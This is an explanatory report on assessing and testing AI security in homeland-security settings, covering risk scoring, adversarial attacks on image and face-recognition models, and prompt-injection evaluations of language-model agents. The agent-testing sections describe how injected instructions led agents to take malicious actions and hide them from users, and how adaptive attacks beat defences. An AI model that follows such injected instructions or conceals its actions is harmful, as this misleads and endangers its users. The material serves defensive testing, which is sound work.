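The first and third paths have the same worst case, but the team knows far less about the third, whose highest estimate is 5,000 times its lowest. The team should therefore find out who can change the training images before it decides what to test. If interviews with the developers showed that the chance of corruption was at most 1 in 2,000 a year, the third path's worst case would fall to 0.25 items, and the disguise should very probably be tested first. A few interviews would cost much less than building and testing a corrupted model.

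### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

Federal agencies have tried to assess AI risks on a much larger scale, but they left out the estimates needed for a ranking. An executive order of October 2023 required the nine agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They sent 17 assessments to DHS, which had given them a template. GAO reviewed the assessments in December 2024 against six activities that it drew from federal guidance.

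| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match these to specific risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one estimated how likely an attack or failure was. None combined likelihood with the magnitude of harm to estimate the level of risk. Sixteen still proposed ways to reduce risk, but without a level of risk, the agencies had no sound basis for deciding which measures to fund first.

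The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. The template also contributed to the problem because it did not call for likelihood or a level of risk. A revised template in August 2024 called for agencies to match safeguards to uses of AI and include percentages or rankings, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every agency concerned. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025.

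DHS missed that date. It told GAO that the guidance was supposed to follow an infrastructure security policy, which a 2025 executive order had paused pending a wider review. In February 2026, the recommendation was still open, and DHS had moved its expected completion date to March 31, 2027.

When DHS writes the guidance, it will need to define likelihood carefully. GAO defines it as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability. This definition is close to susceptibility, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and leaves out how often anyone will try. Two agencies could give the same likelihood to an attack that criminals attempt every week and one that nobody has ever attempted.

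### Are the scores only guesses?

One objection to this kind of scoring is that experts have almost no record against which to check their estimates, because attacks on a baggage model may be extremely rare and a successful one may leave no trace. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so the old scores become less reliable once the agency acts on them.

This objection is largely right about single scores, particularly for the number of attempts. But a team that refuses to estimate still has to pick something to test, and will probably pick whatever is familiar or easy. Written estimates at least let others see and challenge the assumptions. Ranges also help if they are wide enough. Each expert should give a range before hearing the others', because discussion can produce agreement without adding information. If the ranges for two paths overlap almost completely, the team should treat them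 as tied and choose the cheaper test.

Another way to improve the estimates is to watch what people do when they play the attacker. CAOE's *Validating Adaptive Behavior Models of Adversaries for Risk Assessment* describes a project at a DHS-supported research centre, in partnership with TSA. The researchers say historical data can't validate a model of attackers who change their tactics, so they use course-of-action red-teaming, in which participants choose how to attack. They compare the results with historical cases and with a game-theoretic model, which calculates each side's best response to the other. They also aim to give CBP software for running such exercises quickly.

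For the X-ray line, an assessor might give ten small teams the same goal, budget and public information, without showing them the list of attack paths. If eight teams ignored the detection model and tried to recruit an airport worker, the assessor should probably lower the estimated number of attacks on the model. If several found a path not on the list, the assessor would need to correct the process map. The teams' reasons for abandoning a path may also show which safeguards deter people.

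Participants in such exercises don't risk prison as real attackers do, and they may know more about AI or less about smuggling. Their choices also depend on what the organisers tell them. CAOE says the research has given TSA a new way to validate risk models. But its summary includes no figures on how closely the red teams' choices matched those of real attackers, and it doesn't mention attacks on AI. The approach is still more demanding than FRAME's evaluation, because it compares predictions with choices that people made independently.

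Test results should then replace guesses where they can. Suppose the team estimated that a disguised item gets through in 1 to 5 percent of attempts, and then made 60 attempts that all failed. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be almost 5 percent, so the estimate would hardly change. It would take about 300 failed attempts to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent. Even then, the result would cover only the disguises the team tried, and testing cannot measure how many smugglers will try them.

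The team can partly avoid this problem by testing a step that several paths share. All three paths on the X-ray line end with a prohibited item in a bag that has raised no alarm. If officers often find such items anyway, all three paths are less dangerous than they look, regardless of their ranking. If officers almost never look inside those bags, they will probably miss the item in any attack that gets it past the model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

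## Testing the model and the software around it

Component tests estimate the middle factor in the susceptibility formula, the probability that the model errs once the attack has reached it. If testers scan a disguised item 200 times and the detection model misses it 60 times, the estimate for that disguise is 30 percent. Testers also need the miss rate for the same item without the disguise. If the model misses the undisguised item 20 percent of the time, the disguise adds 10 percentage points, and a model immune to disguises would still miss the item 20 percent of the time.

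### Sandia's three-part assessment

The technical tests are steps 5 and 6 of the Sandia method. Smith and colleagues divide them into three parts, which need different kinds of access.

| Part | What the team tests | Access rated critical | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting infrastructure | Data stores, settings files, the saved model, software libraries | Deployed model, other system components, operational environment | An unauthorised person can change the system's output |
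| Attacks on the model | Evasion, poisoning, theft of the model or its data | Training data, evaluation data, trained model | An attack within the agreed limits causes an error or a leak |
| Performance in the place of use | Accuracy on data like that which the system will meet | Training data, evaluation data, model source code | Accuracy falls, the data is unrepresentative, or nobody can reproduce the vendor's result |

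To test the infrastructure, the team tries to interfere at each handover on the process map. It checks the software libraries for known flaws and finds out who can overwrite a database entry, edit a threshold or swap the saved model. At the arrivals booth, a tester might log in to a copy of the system with an airline employee's permissions and try to replace a photograph in the gallery. The tester should then run a match to confirm the result changed, since the system may never read the altered file. These tests also provide evidence for the first factor in the formula by showing how hard the gallery is to reach.

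Machine learning specialists work with people who know the mission to choose techniques for attacking the model. These techniques fit the description of the attacker that the team agreed on at the start. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, suggests recording how easy, feasible and stealthy each attack is, as well as its effect on the model's output.

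The performance tests matter for security because a smuggler doesn't need an adversarial technique if the model already fails on winter coats or in one badly lit lane. The team compares the training data with samples from where the model is used and, if it can, retrains and evaluates the model independently. It also checks how the developer split the data, because the reported accuracy will be too high if images of the same bag appear in both the training and evaluation sets.

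Smith and colleagues provide a rubric that rates performance as high, medium or low risk. Signs of high risk include a vendor that provides no data and a model that behaves differently once it is part of the full system. The rubric is weaker on attacks because its criterion is whether defences are "in place", so a system could earn credit for a defence that nobody has tried to beat. The team should rely on its own attack tests to judge whether defences work.

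Testers then have to explain each finding in terms that make sense to the people who run the process. Smith uses a table that traces a technical risk through its consequences for the model, the system and the application. For a baggage line, an entry might start with "airport staff can edit the threshold file" and continue through "the model raises fewer alarms" to "officers search fewer bags that contain prohibited items".

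### Digital and physical tests of image models

Testers alter the image file in a digital test and something in front of the sensor in a physical test. Digital results apply directly when a service accepts uploaded photographs or an intruder can already tamper with the images. They apply much less directly to a traveller at a booth, who can't choose the value of each pixel.

Distance is the easiest obstacle to calculate. Suppose a camera's image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers a scene 10 metres across at a distance of 25 metres. Each pixel covers 5 millimetres, so a printed detail 2 centimetres wide spans four pixels. At 500 metres, without zooming, the scene is 200 metres across and each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so the detail disappears. If the software then shrinks the image to 500 pixels wide before passing it to the model, each pixel covers 40 centimetres. This loss of detail is why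 RAND's printed patches stopped working as the drone climbed. A zoom lens would restore some of the detail, so testers need to use the same settings as operators.

Printing, lighting and sensor processing also alter the attack. A printer may not reproduce the colours the attacker calculated, and those colours look different in low sun. The camera adjusts its exposure, removes noise and compresses the image, any of which may erase a delicate pattern. A pattern designed for visible light may not appear on a thermal camera.

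These obstacles give less protection at a face-matching booth, where the camera is close and the lighting is steady. Attackers may also be able to choose when to attack. If an attack on a surveillance tower works in 2 percent of trials overall but in 40 percent of those at dusk, an intruder who knows this will wait for dusk. Testers should therefore report results for each set of conditions as well as the average.

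A sensible order is to start with digital tests, which are cheap and can find the worst cases, and then simulate the effects of distance and lighting. Attacks that still work can then be tested on the real sensor. The team should also try a few crude physical attacks without testing them digitally first, because criminals often use such attacks.

Software tools help mainly with the digital stage. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM created, contains more than 30 evasion attacks and works with the main machine-learning frameworks. IBM worked with a testing programme at the Defense Department's chief digital and AI office to build the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART focuses on military needs such as drones and surveillance, so it is better suited to testing a border tower than a chatbot.

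Oak Ridge's Lantern is an interactive interface for ART. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lantern* that researchers usually run one attack on thousands of images and report the average success rate, whereas a real attacker may need to alter only one image and can keep adjusting the attack until it works. Lantern lets a user choose an image and a model, mark which part of the image may be changed, and see the result immediately. In one example, the user alters only a minivan's bumper to try to make the model label the vehicle a sports car. In another, a standard attack on a face recognition model leaves obvious noise in the picture, and the user adjusts the settings until the change is subtle.

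Lantern is designed for people who aren't machine-learning experts, so a screening officer could help choose changes that colleagues would overlook. But a successful attack in Lantern shows only that an attack on that image is possible, and the examples are all digital. To get a probability for the formula, the team would have to repeat the tailored attack on new images and then with the real sensor.

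### Tests of language-model agents

An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to send messages or change records, so an attacker can trick it into taking harmful actions as well as giving bad answers. Tests of agents should therefore check what the agent did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls specific functions with the correct arguments. If ICE's tip-sorting software could update records, testers would check the database to see whether an injected instruction had closed an urgent tip.

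*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early government test of this kind, published in January 2025 by NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

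The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular office.

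The testers also repeated each attack, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. The actual rate was probably lower because the agent nearly always resisted some of the attacks, so an agency has to repeat the attack on each task to measure the effect of repeated tries and can't work it out from the average alone.

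Results for each task also matter because the harm varies, so an agency can learn little about its risk from an average across tasks. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI found that attacks aimed at this second task often succeeded.

### Results from 2026

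The models in the 2025 test are now old, and newer ones resist the same attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second check required its reply to the user to hide the attack. In one scenario, attackers had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would see nothing wrong.

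The 0.5 percent figure is the success rate across all attempts, including those by beginners and people trying out ideas. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35 percent. An agency worried about a persistent attacker should pay more attention to the 35 percent figure. But the competition also favoured attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn of conversation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always more robust, so a buyer can't judge a model's robustness by its general ability.

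Later figures from Anthropic vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. An agency that bought the model to operate old case-management software through its screens would learn almost nothing from the coding result.

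Anthropic reported that no attacks on the newer Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

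This is real progress, but much of the evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and independent government figures have become scarcer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI, formerly CAISI, had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. It still issues guidance, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for comment in November, but an agency can't use guidance in place of test results.

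The choice of attacker and scoring method can also change a result. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, was trained against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when using it to compare models from different developers. Another developer's model might look safer because Shade has had less training against it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model acting as judge counted 19.6 percent of attack runs as successful, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4 percent. Testers should review a sample of the disputed runs by hand before using either number in the formula.

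### Why the tester must know about the defence

Attackers will try to get round a defence, so testing it only with attacks that predate it shows how it performs against people who don't adapt. In an adaptive test, testers get a description of the defence and time to design attacks against it. The 2018 study described earlier used this method to break seven of nine published defences for image models.

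*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference for seven agents that browse the web. It first tried a fixed set of injections on 1,024 tasks, then revised each one based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. The fixed injections succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks. The table gives rounded results for four of the agents.

| Agent's model | Fixed injections | Revised injections | Revised, aiming for a false answer | Revised, aiming to change something |
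|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on the fixed test, but Sonnet 5 did much better when the attacker could adapt. The last two columns are also relevant to TSA's Answer Engine. Attackers found it easier to make these models give false answers, so a chatbot that only gives answers may not be safer than an agent that changes records. Whether a false answer does any harm depends on the officer who receives it.

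A good result against an adaptive attacker means little if the attacker is weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Siren, the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker available, very rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. The paper then used a group of AI agents that shared notes while searching for attacks, and found that current models were still vulnerable. An agency that had tested only with Siren might have wrongly concluded that its system was safe from prompt injection.

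Testers can guard against this mistake by first running their attack with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, it is too weak to test the defence. They should develop attacks on one set of tasks or images and measure success on another, as the 2025 testers did, and they should state how much time and computing power they used. After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers need to design new attacks, since the old ones may fail only because the developer has seen them.

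Managers may object that an adaptive test exaggerates the danger because outsiders won't know how the defence works. That may be true for now, and the team can test with and without knowledge of the defence and report both results. The difference shows how much the agency depends on keeping the defence secret. If the product is sold to other customers, an attacker may be able to buy a copy and study it.

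Testing the model with and without its safeguards is also worthwhile. When Anthropic attacked its browser extension, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the old safeguards, and 1.4 percent with improved ones. A customer would need the first figure to see that the old safeguards added very little protection.

### Does AI need its own kind of testing?

Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa of CISA, in *Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*, argue that AI red-teaming belongs within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that developers have applied to software for more than four decades. They answer three claims that AI is too different:

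- **AI can endanger people.** So can ordinary software. In 1986, flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
- **Testers must check that AI works in unfamiliar conditions.** Engineers already do this for automatic braking, which has to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- **AI is unpredictable.** Ordinary software can be too. The Therac-25 flaw was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations happen to run, and such errors are often hard to reproduce.

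This argument is persuasive about how to organise testing. A single testing programme would be more likely to catch attacks that the separate AI and security reviews described earlier would both miss. It would also cost less than two programmes. CISA already includes AI systems in its security evaluation services.

Spring and Singh Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and some changes of technique, but repairing a model differs from repairing other software more than their examples suggest. Once engineers find a race condition, they can change the faulty code and check that the fault is gone. When a detection model misses a disguised item, there is usually no faulty line to change, so developers retrain the model. Retraining may leave it vulnerable to a slightly different disguise or make it worse at finding something else, so testers have to repeat earlier tests as well as the one that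 failed.

A model also lacks a full specification, because nobody can list every X-ray image that should raise an alarm. Testing it only against requirements is therefore risky. Smith distinguishes such testing from a cyber assessment, which looks for vulnerabilities even in a system that meets its requirements. A requirement for machine learning might be that "certain defenses" are in place, and a product could meet it while remaining easy to attack. An agency that puts AI red-teaming into its ordinary software tests should leave testers free to look for failures that no requirement covers.

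### When the vendor withholds the model

Vendors often refuse to share a model or its training data, and Smith notes that assessors generally receive only documentation before they use the system. Assessors may then have to test the finished product by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. An agency can seek better access when it negotiates the purchase contract.

Such black-box tests can prove that a weakness exists. Participants in the 2026 competition broke all 13 models without access to their internals. Testers can also measure how often a particular attack works, compare two products under the same conditions, and repeat a test after an update. Much of the infrastructure assessment can go ahead too, because Smith and colleagues rate training data as a low priority for it.

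Backdoors are much harder to find this way, since testers would have to find the pattern that triggers the error by chance. Testers also can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because they didn't find the right change. And if a vendor updates an online model without notice, last month's result may be for a model that is no longer in use.

The team can develop attacks on a substitute model and then try them on the product, but the results depend on which substitute it uses. In the competition data, none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. A team that uses a weak substitute because it is free and easy to run may wrongly conclude that the product is safe. Dziemian and colleagues warn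 that the transfer rates may be inflated because participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another.

There are intermediate options. The vendor could let testers use the model only on its premises, or run their attacks itself while they watch. It could also provide the model's numerical scores instead of only "alarm" or "no alarm", so that testers could see whether a change was moving the model towards an error.

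Without this access, the agency should treat a black-box result as a lower limit on what a capable attacker could achieve. It therefore can't use the result as the ceiling on susceptibility described earlier, or as a reason to skip the test with officers.

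## Testing the whole process with its staff

A test of the detection model can measure how often a disguised item gets past the machine, but not how often it would then get past the officers, which is the last factor in the susceptibility formula. To estimate that factor, the assessor needs a process test, in which the attack has to get past the staff as well. Process tests range from a discussion in a meeting room to an undercover attempt at a working checkpoint, and the more realistic ones cost more and disturb more people.

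### Four kinds of process test

In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who run a process talk through an attack. A facilitator might tell a checkpoint's managers that somebody may have tampered with last week's update to the detection model, then ask who can restore the old version, how long that would take, and what happens to the passengers who have already gone through. The discussion may reveal a decision that nobody thinks is theirs to make. It can't produce an error rate, because people only describe what they would do, and they may act differently when there is a queue.

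In a **scenario test**, volunteers go through a complete system in a controlled replica of the place where it is used. The testers know who is an impostor and which bags contain a prohibited item, and they can repeat an attack hundreds of times without endangering a flight. The officers know that nothing serious will happen if they make a mistake.

An **announced live test** takes place on a working lane with staff who know about it. It includes the real equipment, its current settings and local habits that a laboratory test would miss. Staff who expect an attack are probably more alert than usual, so an attack that gets past them would very probably work on an ordinary day, but one that they catch might still work when they aren't expecting it.

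A **covert test**, in which front-line staff don't know they're being tested, is the closest an agency can come to a real attack.

| Form | What it measures | What it disturbs | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Whether staff know who decides what, and whether the fallback is workable | A few hours of managers' time | Secure notes, since they list weaknesses; no punishment for honest answers |
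| Scenario test | Error rates of the system and its users under set conditions | Staff time and a spare lane or laboratory | Volunteers' consent, protection of their biometric data, the same settings as in service |
| Announced live test | Performance of the real equipment with alert staff | Queues and some travellers' journeys | Harmless replicas, separate test records, a way to stop at once |
| Covert test | Performance of staff who expect an ordinary shift | Queues, morale and possibly safety, if somebody reacts with force | Senior authorisation, a warning to police, harmless replicas, a debriefing, fair treatment of staff who fail |

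Live tests of attacks on AI need extra precautions. If the agency retrains its model on images from daily operations, testers must first remove their own images, or the test could poison the training data. A tester who replaces a photograph in the border gallery should change a colleague's record, never a real traveller's, and restore it afterwards. Some tests should not be run on a working lane. If testers raised the alarm threshold to see whether anyone noticed, real passengers would pass through a weaker check during the test.

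### Scenario tests of biometric systems

Biometrics specialists have the most developed methods for scenario tests. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation under ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric performance. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images. A scenario evaluation puts people through a complete system in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures a system in the place where it is used, with its actual users.

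Operational evaluation has a serious limitation for security, because evaluators at a real port of entry usually don't know which travellers are impostors. They can count the people the system fails to match and check why, but an impostor it accepts looks like any other successful match. Measuring false matches therefore requires either a scenario test or testers who pose as impostors in the live process.

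The DHS Science and Technology Directorate uses the Maryland Test Facility for much of this work. Volunteers there walk up to cameras much as travellers would, and staff record whether each system takes a usable picture, whether it matches the picture correctly and how long this takes. A technology evaluation uses existing pictures, so it doesn't test whether the system can take a usable one. If a system took a usable picture of 95 percent of travellers and correctly matched 99 percent of those pictures, it would succeed for only about 94 percent of travellers.

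The department published results for its working systems in January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* reported that face recognition and face capture systems, such as traveller identity checks, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average. The directorate, the programme teams and the Maryland facility carried out the tests. A September 2023 directive required them, partly to ensure that the technology did not produce biased or inaccurate results, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). A system could meet both aims without being tested against attempts to deceive it.

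The remote identity validation demonstrations described earlier came closer to an attack test. They had separate tracks for spotting fraudulent documents, matching a selfie to a document, and detecting presentation attacks. The aggregate results that DHS released were mixed. They show that products differ a great deal, but a buyer still has to test the product on offer.

### Two error rates for presentation attacks

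ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, has two main error rates:

- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine presentations.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that the system rejects as attacks.

Testers calculate the rate of wrongly accepted attacks separately for each type of attack, because an average would hide the most effective type. Suppose a system wrongly accepts none of 100 printed photographs and 12 of 100 masks. The average is 6 percent, but an attacker who knows that masks can fool the system will use one, so the relevant rate is 12 percent.

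Testers must also use the same setting to measure how often the system accepts impostors and how often it rejects genuine travellers, because a vendor could bring the first rate down to zero by making the system reject everybody. Even a modest rate of wrongful rejections affects the staff. If the system wrongly rejects 2 percent of genuine travellers and one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, officers will deal with about 2,000 false alarms for every impostor who appears, and they may reasonably come to assume that every alarm is false.

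The first rate also does not measure the chance that an impostor gets in, because a mask may pass as a living face without resembling the person whose identity the impostor wants. The mask then has to produce a match, for which the standard has a separate measure, and the impostor still has to get past the officer.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists have tested several of the difficulties that officers face when they review a model's output, including the rarity of real threats. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and other colleagues found the same effect in newly trained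 airport screeners.

The rarity of threats also affects the design of the test. If every third bag in a scenario test contains a weapon, the results will overstate how well officers perform on a normal shift. But realistic proportions may require thousands of harmless bags for each dangerous one. TSA partly avoids this problem by projecting fictional threat items onto X-ray images of real bags, a practice that FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* lists among the agency's measures of screener performance. An assessor could use such images to estimate how often officers find an item without help from the detection model, but would first have to find out whether the fictional item passes through the model before the officer sees it.

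In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and length of service made no clear difference to their accuracy. An agency therefore can't assume that an experienced officer will catch an impostor whom the face recognition system has accepted.

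Face morphs make the comparison even harder. A morph blends two people's faces, and both may be able to use it on one identity document. In *Fraudulent ID Using Face Morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) found that people who had received no warning accepted an equal blend as a match 68 percent of the time. In a second experiment, people given brief guidance on spotting morphs did so 21 percent of the time. However, these morphs were fairly crude. When Kramer and other colleagues used better ones in *Face Morphing Attacks* (2019), training produced no improvement, and a simple computer model did better than the human participants. An agency that trained and tested its officers only on obvious morphs would get a reassuring result that showed little about whether they could detect better ones.

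Reviewers may also defer to the machine. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin of the Maryland Test Facility asked several hundred volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces the same or different. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the scale, whether the source was given as a computer or a person. They changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well the volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs.

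An invented example shows why this shift matters. Suppose an officer's impression of similarity averages 0 for pairs of different people and 2 for pairs of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. An officer who accepts every pair above 1 will let in 16 percent of impostors and turn away 16 percent of genuine travellers. If the word "match" on the display lowers the cut-off to 0.5, the officer will let in 31 percent of impostors and turn away 7 percent of genuine travellers, despite looking just as carefully as before. At a booth where nearly everybody is genuine, the lower cut-off reduces total mistakes, so managers might see it as an improvement.

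None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, because most participants were looking at pictures on a screen, whereas a border officer can ask questions and read the traveller's record. The experiments are more useful for deciding what a process test must reproduce: rare attacks, good forgeries, and a display that shows the model's result.

### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

TSA checkpoints have the longest public record of covert testing in homeland security. The tests measure screening as a whole and were not designed around attacks on AI. The most famous results became public in June 2015, when ABC News's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that testers from the Inspector General's office had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary,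 did not confirm the number and said the results were classified (*Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures*, GBH, 2015), but government officials confirmed it to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, carried by WTVR, 2015). Johnson moved TSA's acting head to another job and ordered new training.

In one attempt, a tester set off the metal detector, and an officer patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back. In a test of the detector alone, this would have been a success, although the process failed at the pat-down.

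In 2013, John Pistole, then head of TSA, had answered results like these by describing the agency's own red team as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could build devices beyond the ability of real attackers. This is a fair objection to some red-team results, but it does not fit the 2015 tests well. Roth (2015), then Inspector General, told senators in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. He said they had tested eight airports, while the press had reported dozens. The tests covered the system as a whole and found failures in technology, procedures and people.

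Those tests covered body scanners, the automated target recognition software that marks suspicious areas on a passenger's body, and the officers who respond (Bumgardner, 2019, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*). The public record does not separate the software's misses from the officers'. Finding the cause of a failure can be hard. An earlier round of tests, in 2014, showed that TSA had no process for doing so when equipment failed a test of checked baggage screening, and could not independently establish whether its explosives detectors were working to the correct standard.

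The Inspector General's office tested checkpoints at 20 airports in 2017 and again found human, technical and procedural failures. By June 2019, TSA had completed action on one of the eight resulting recommendations.

### How TSA chose and ran its own tests

TSA also tests itself, and it has had trouble keeping those tests secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the work of two TSA offices. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system, while the Security Operations office tested only whether officers followed existing procedures.

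Security Operations had two sets of testers run the same scenarios. Teams from headquarters travelled to airports, while about 80 local teams tested the airports where their own managers worked. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, officers detected fewer items when headquarters ran the test, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit in every six-month period. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit.

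GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons when they watched the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as he routinely did. At another, an officer told the auditors that colleagues recognised the test bag because the airport always used the same one. Local teams also put together their own test items, so some were probably easier to find than others. The local results effectively came from a mixture of covert and announced tests, and TSA had reported those results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

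Inspection ran its tests more carefully. It chose airports at random, sent testers who had not recently visited them, gave each tester a detailed cover story, and did not tell the airport's TSA director until just before the test began. It tested several checkpoints at the same time and then left, because it had no reliable way to stop word from spreading after the first round. It also excluded results from officers who had already been tested with the same item, and required a confidence interval with every detection rate. Any agency planning a covert test of an AI-enabled process could copy these rules.

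The choice of scenarios was weaker. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attacks through PreCheck lanes, where approved passengers get lighter screening. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in fiscal year 2017 involved a PreCheck lane. Staff chose scenarios mainly by using their professional judgement about which procedures officers tended to get wrong.

TSA has since tied its choice of scenarios to its risk assessments. This should produce better tests of known threats, but it won't lead anyone to test an attack on a detection model unless the risk assessment includes one. There is reason to check whether it does, because none of the seventeen sector assessments described earlier evaluated the level of risk.

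### What happened to the findings

TSA did not always fix the weaknesses that Inspection found. Inspection had submitted nine to an agency-wide process that TSA created in 2015 to resolve such problems. By September 2018, that process had not formally resolved any of them, although TSA had closed one after the responsible office changed its policy. Three had waited four to seven months for TSA to name an office to lead the work. TSA had taken interim steps on some of the others.

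TSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations and has since carried them out. A senior committee must now name an owner for each weakness within 60 days, and TSA reviews each weakness quarterly. TSA also concluded that its earlier results were too unreliable for national analysis. When GAO closed the recommendations, it recorded that in March 2020 TSA had introduced Index Testing, a programme that uses standard items, specially trained teams and a nationally representative sample of airports.

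The Inspector General's office sent red teams to checkpoints again and issued a classified report in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The auditors had questioned whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a July 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations. In a March 4, 2026 memo, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

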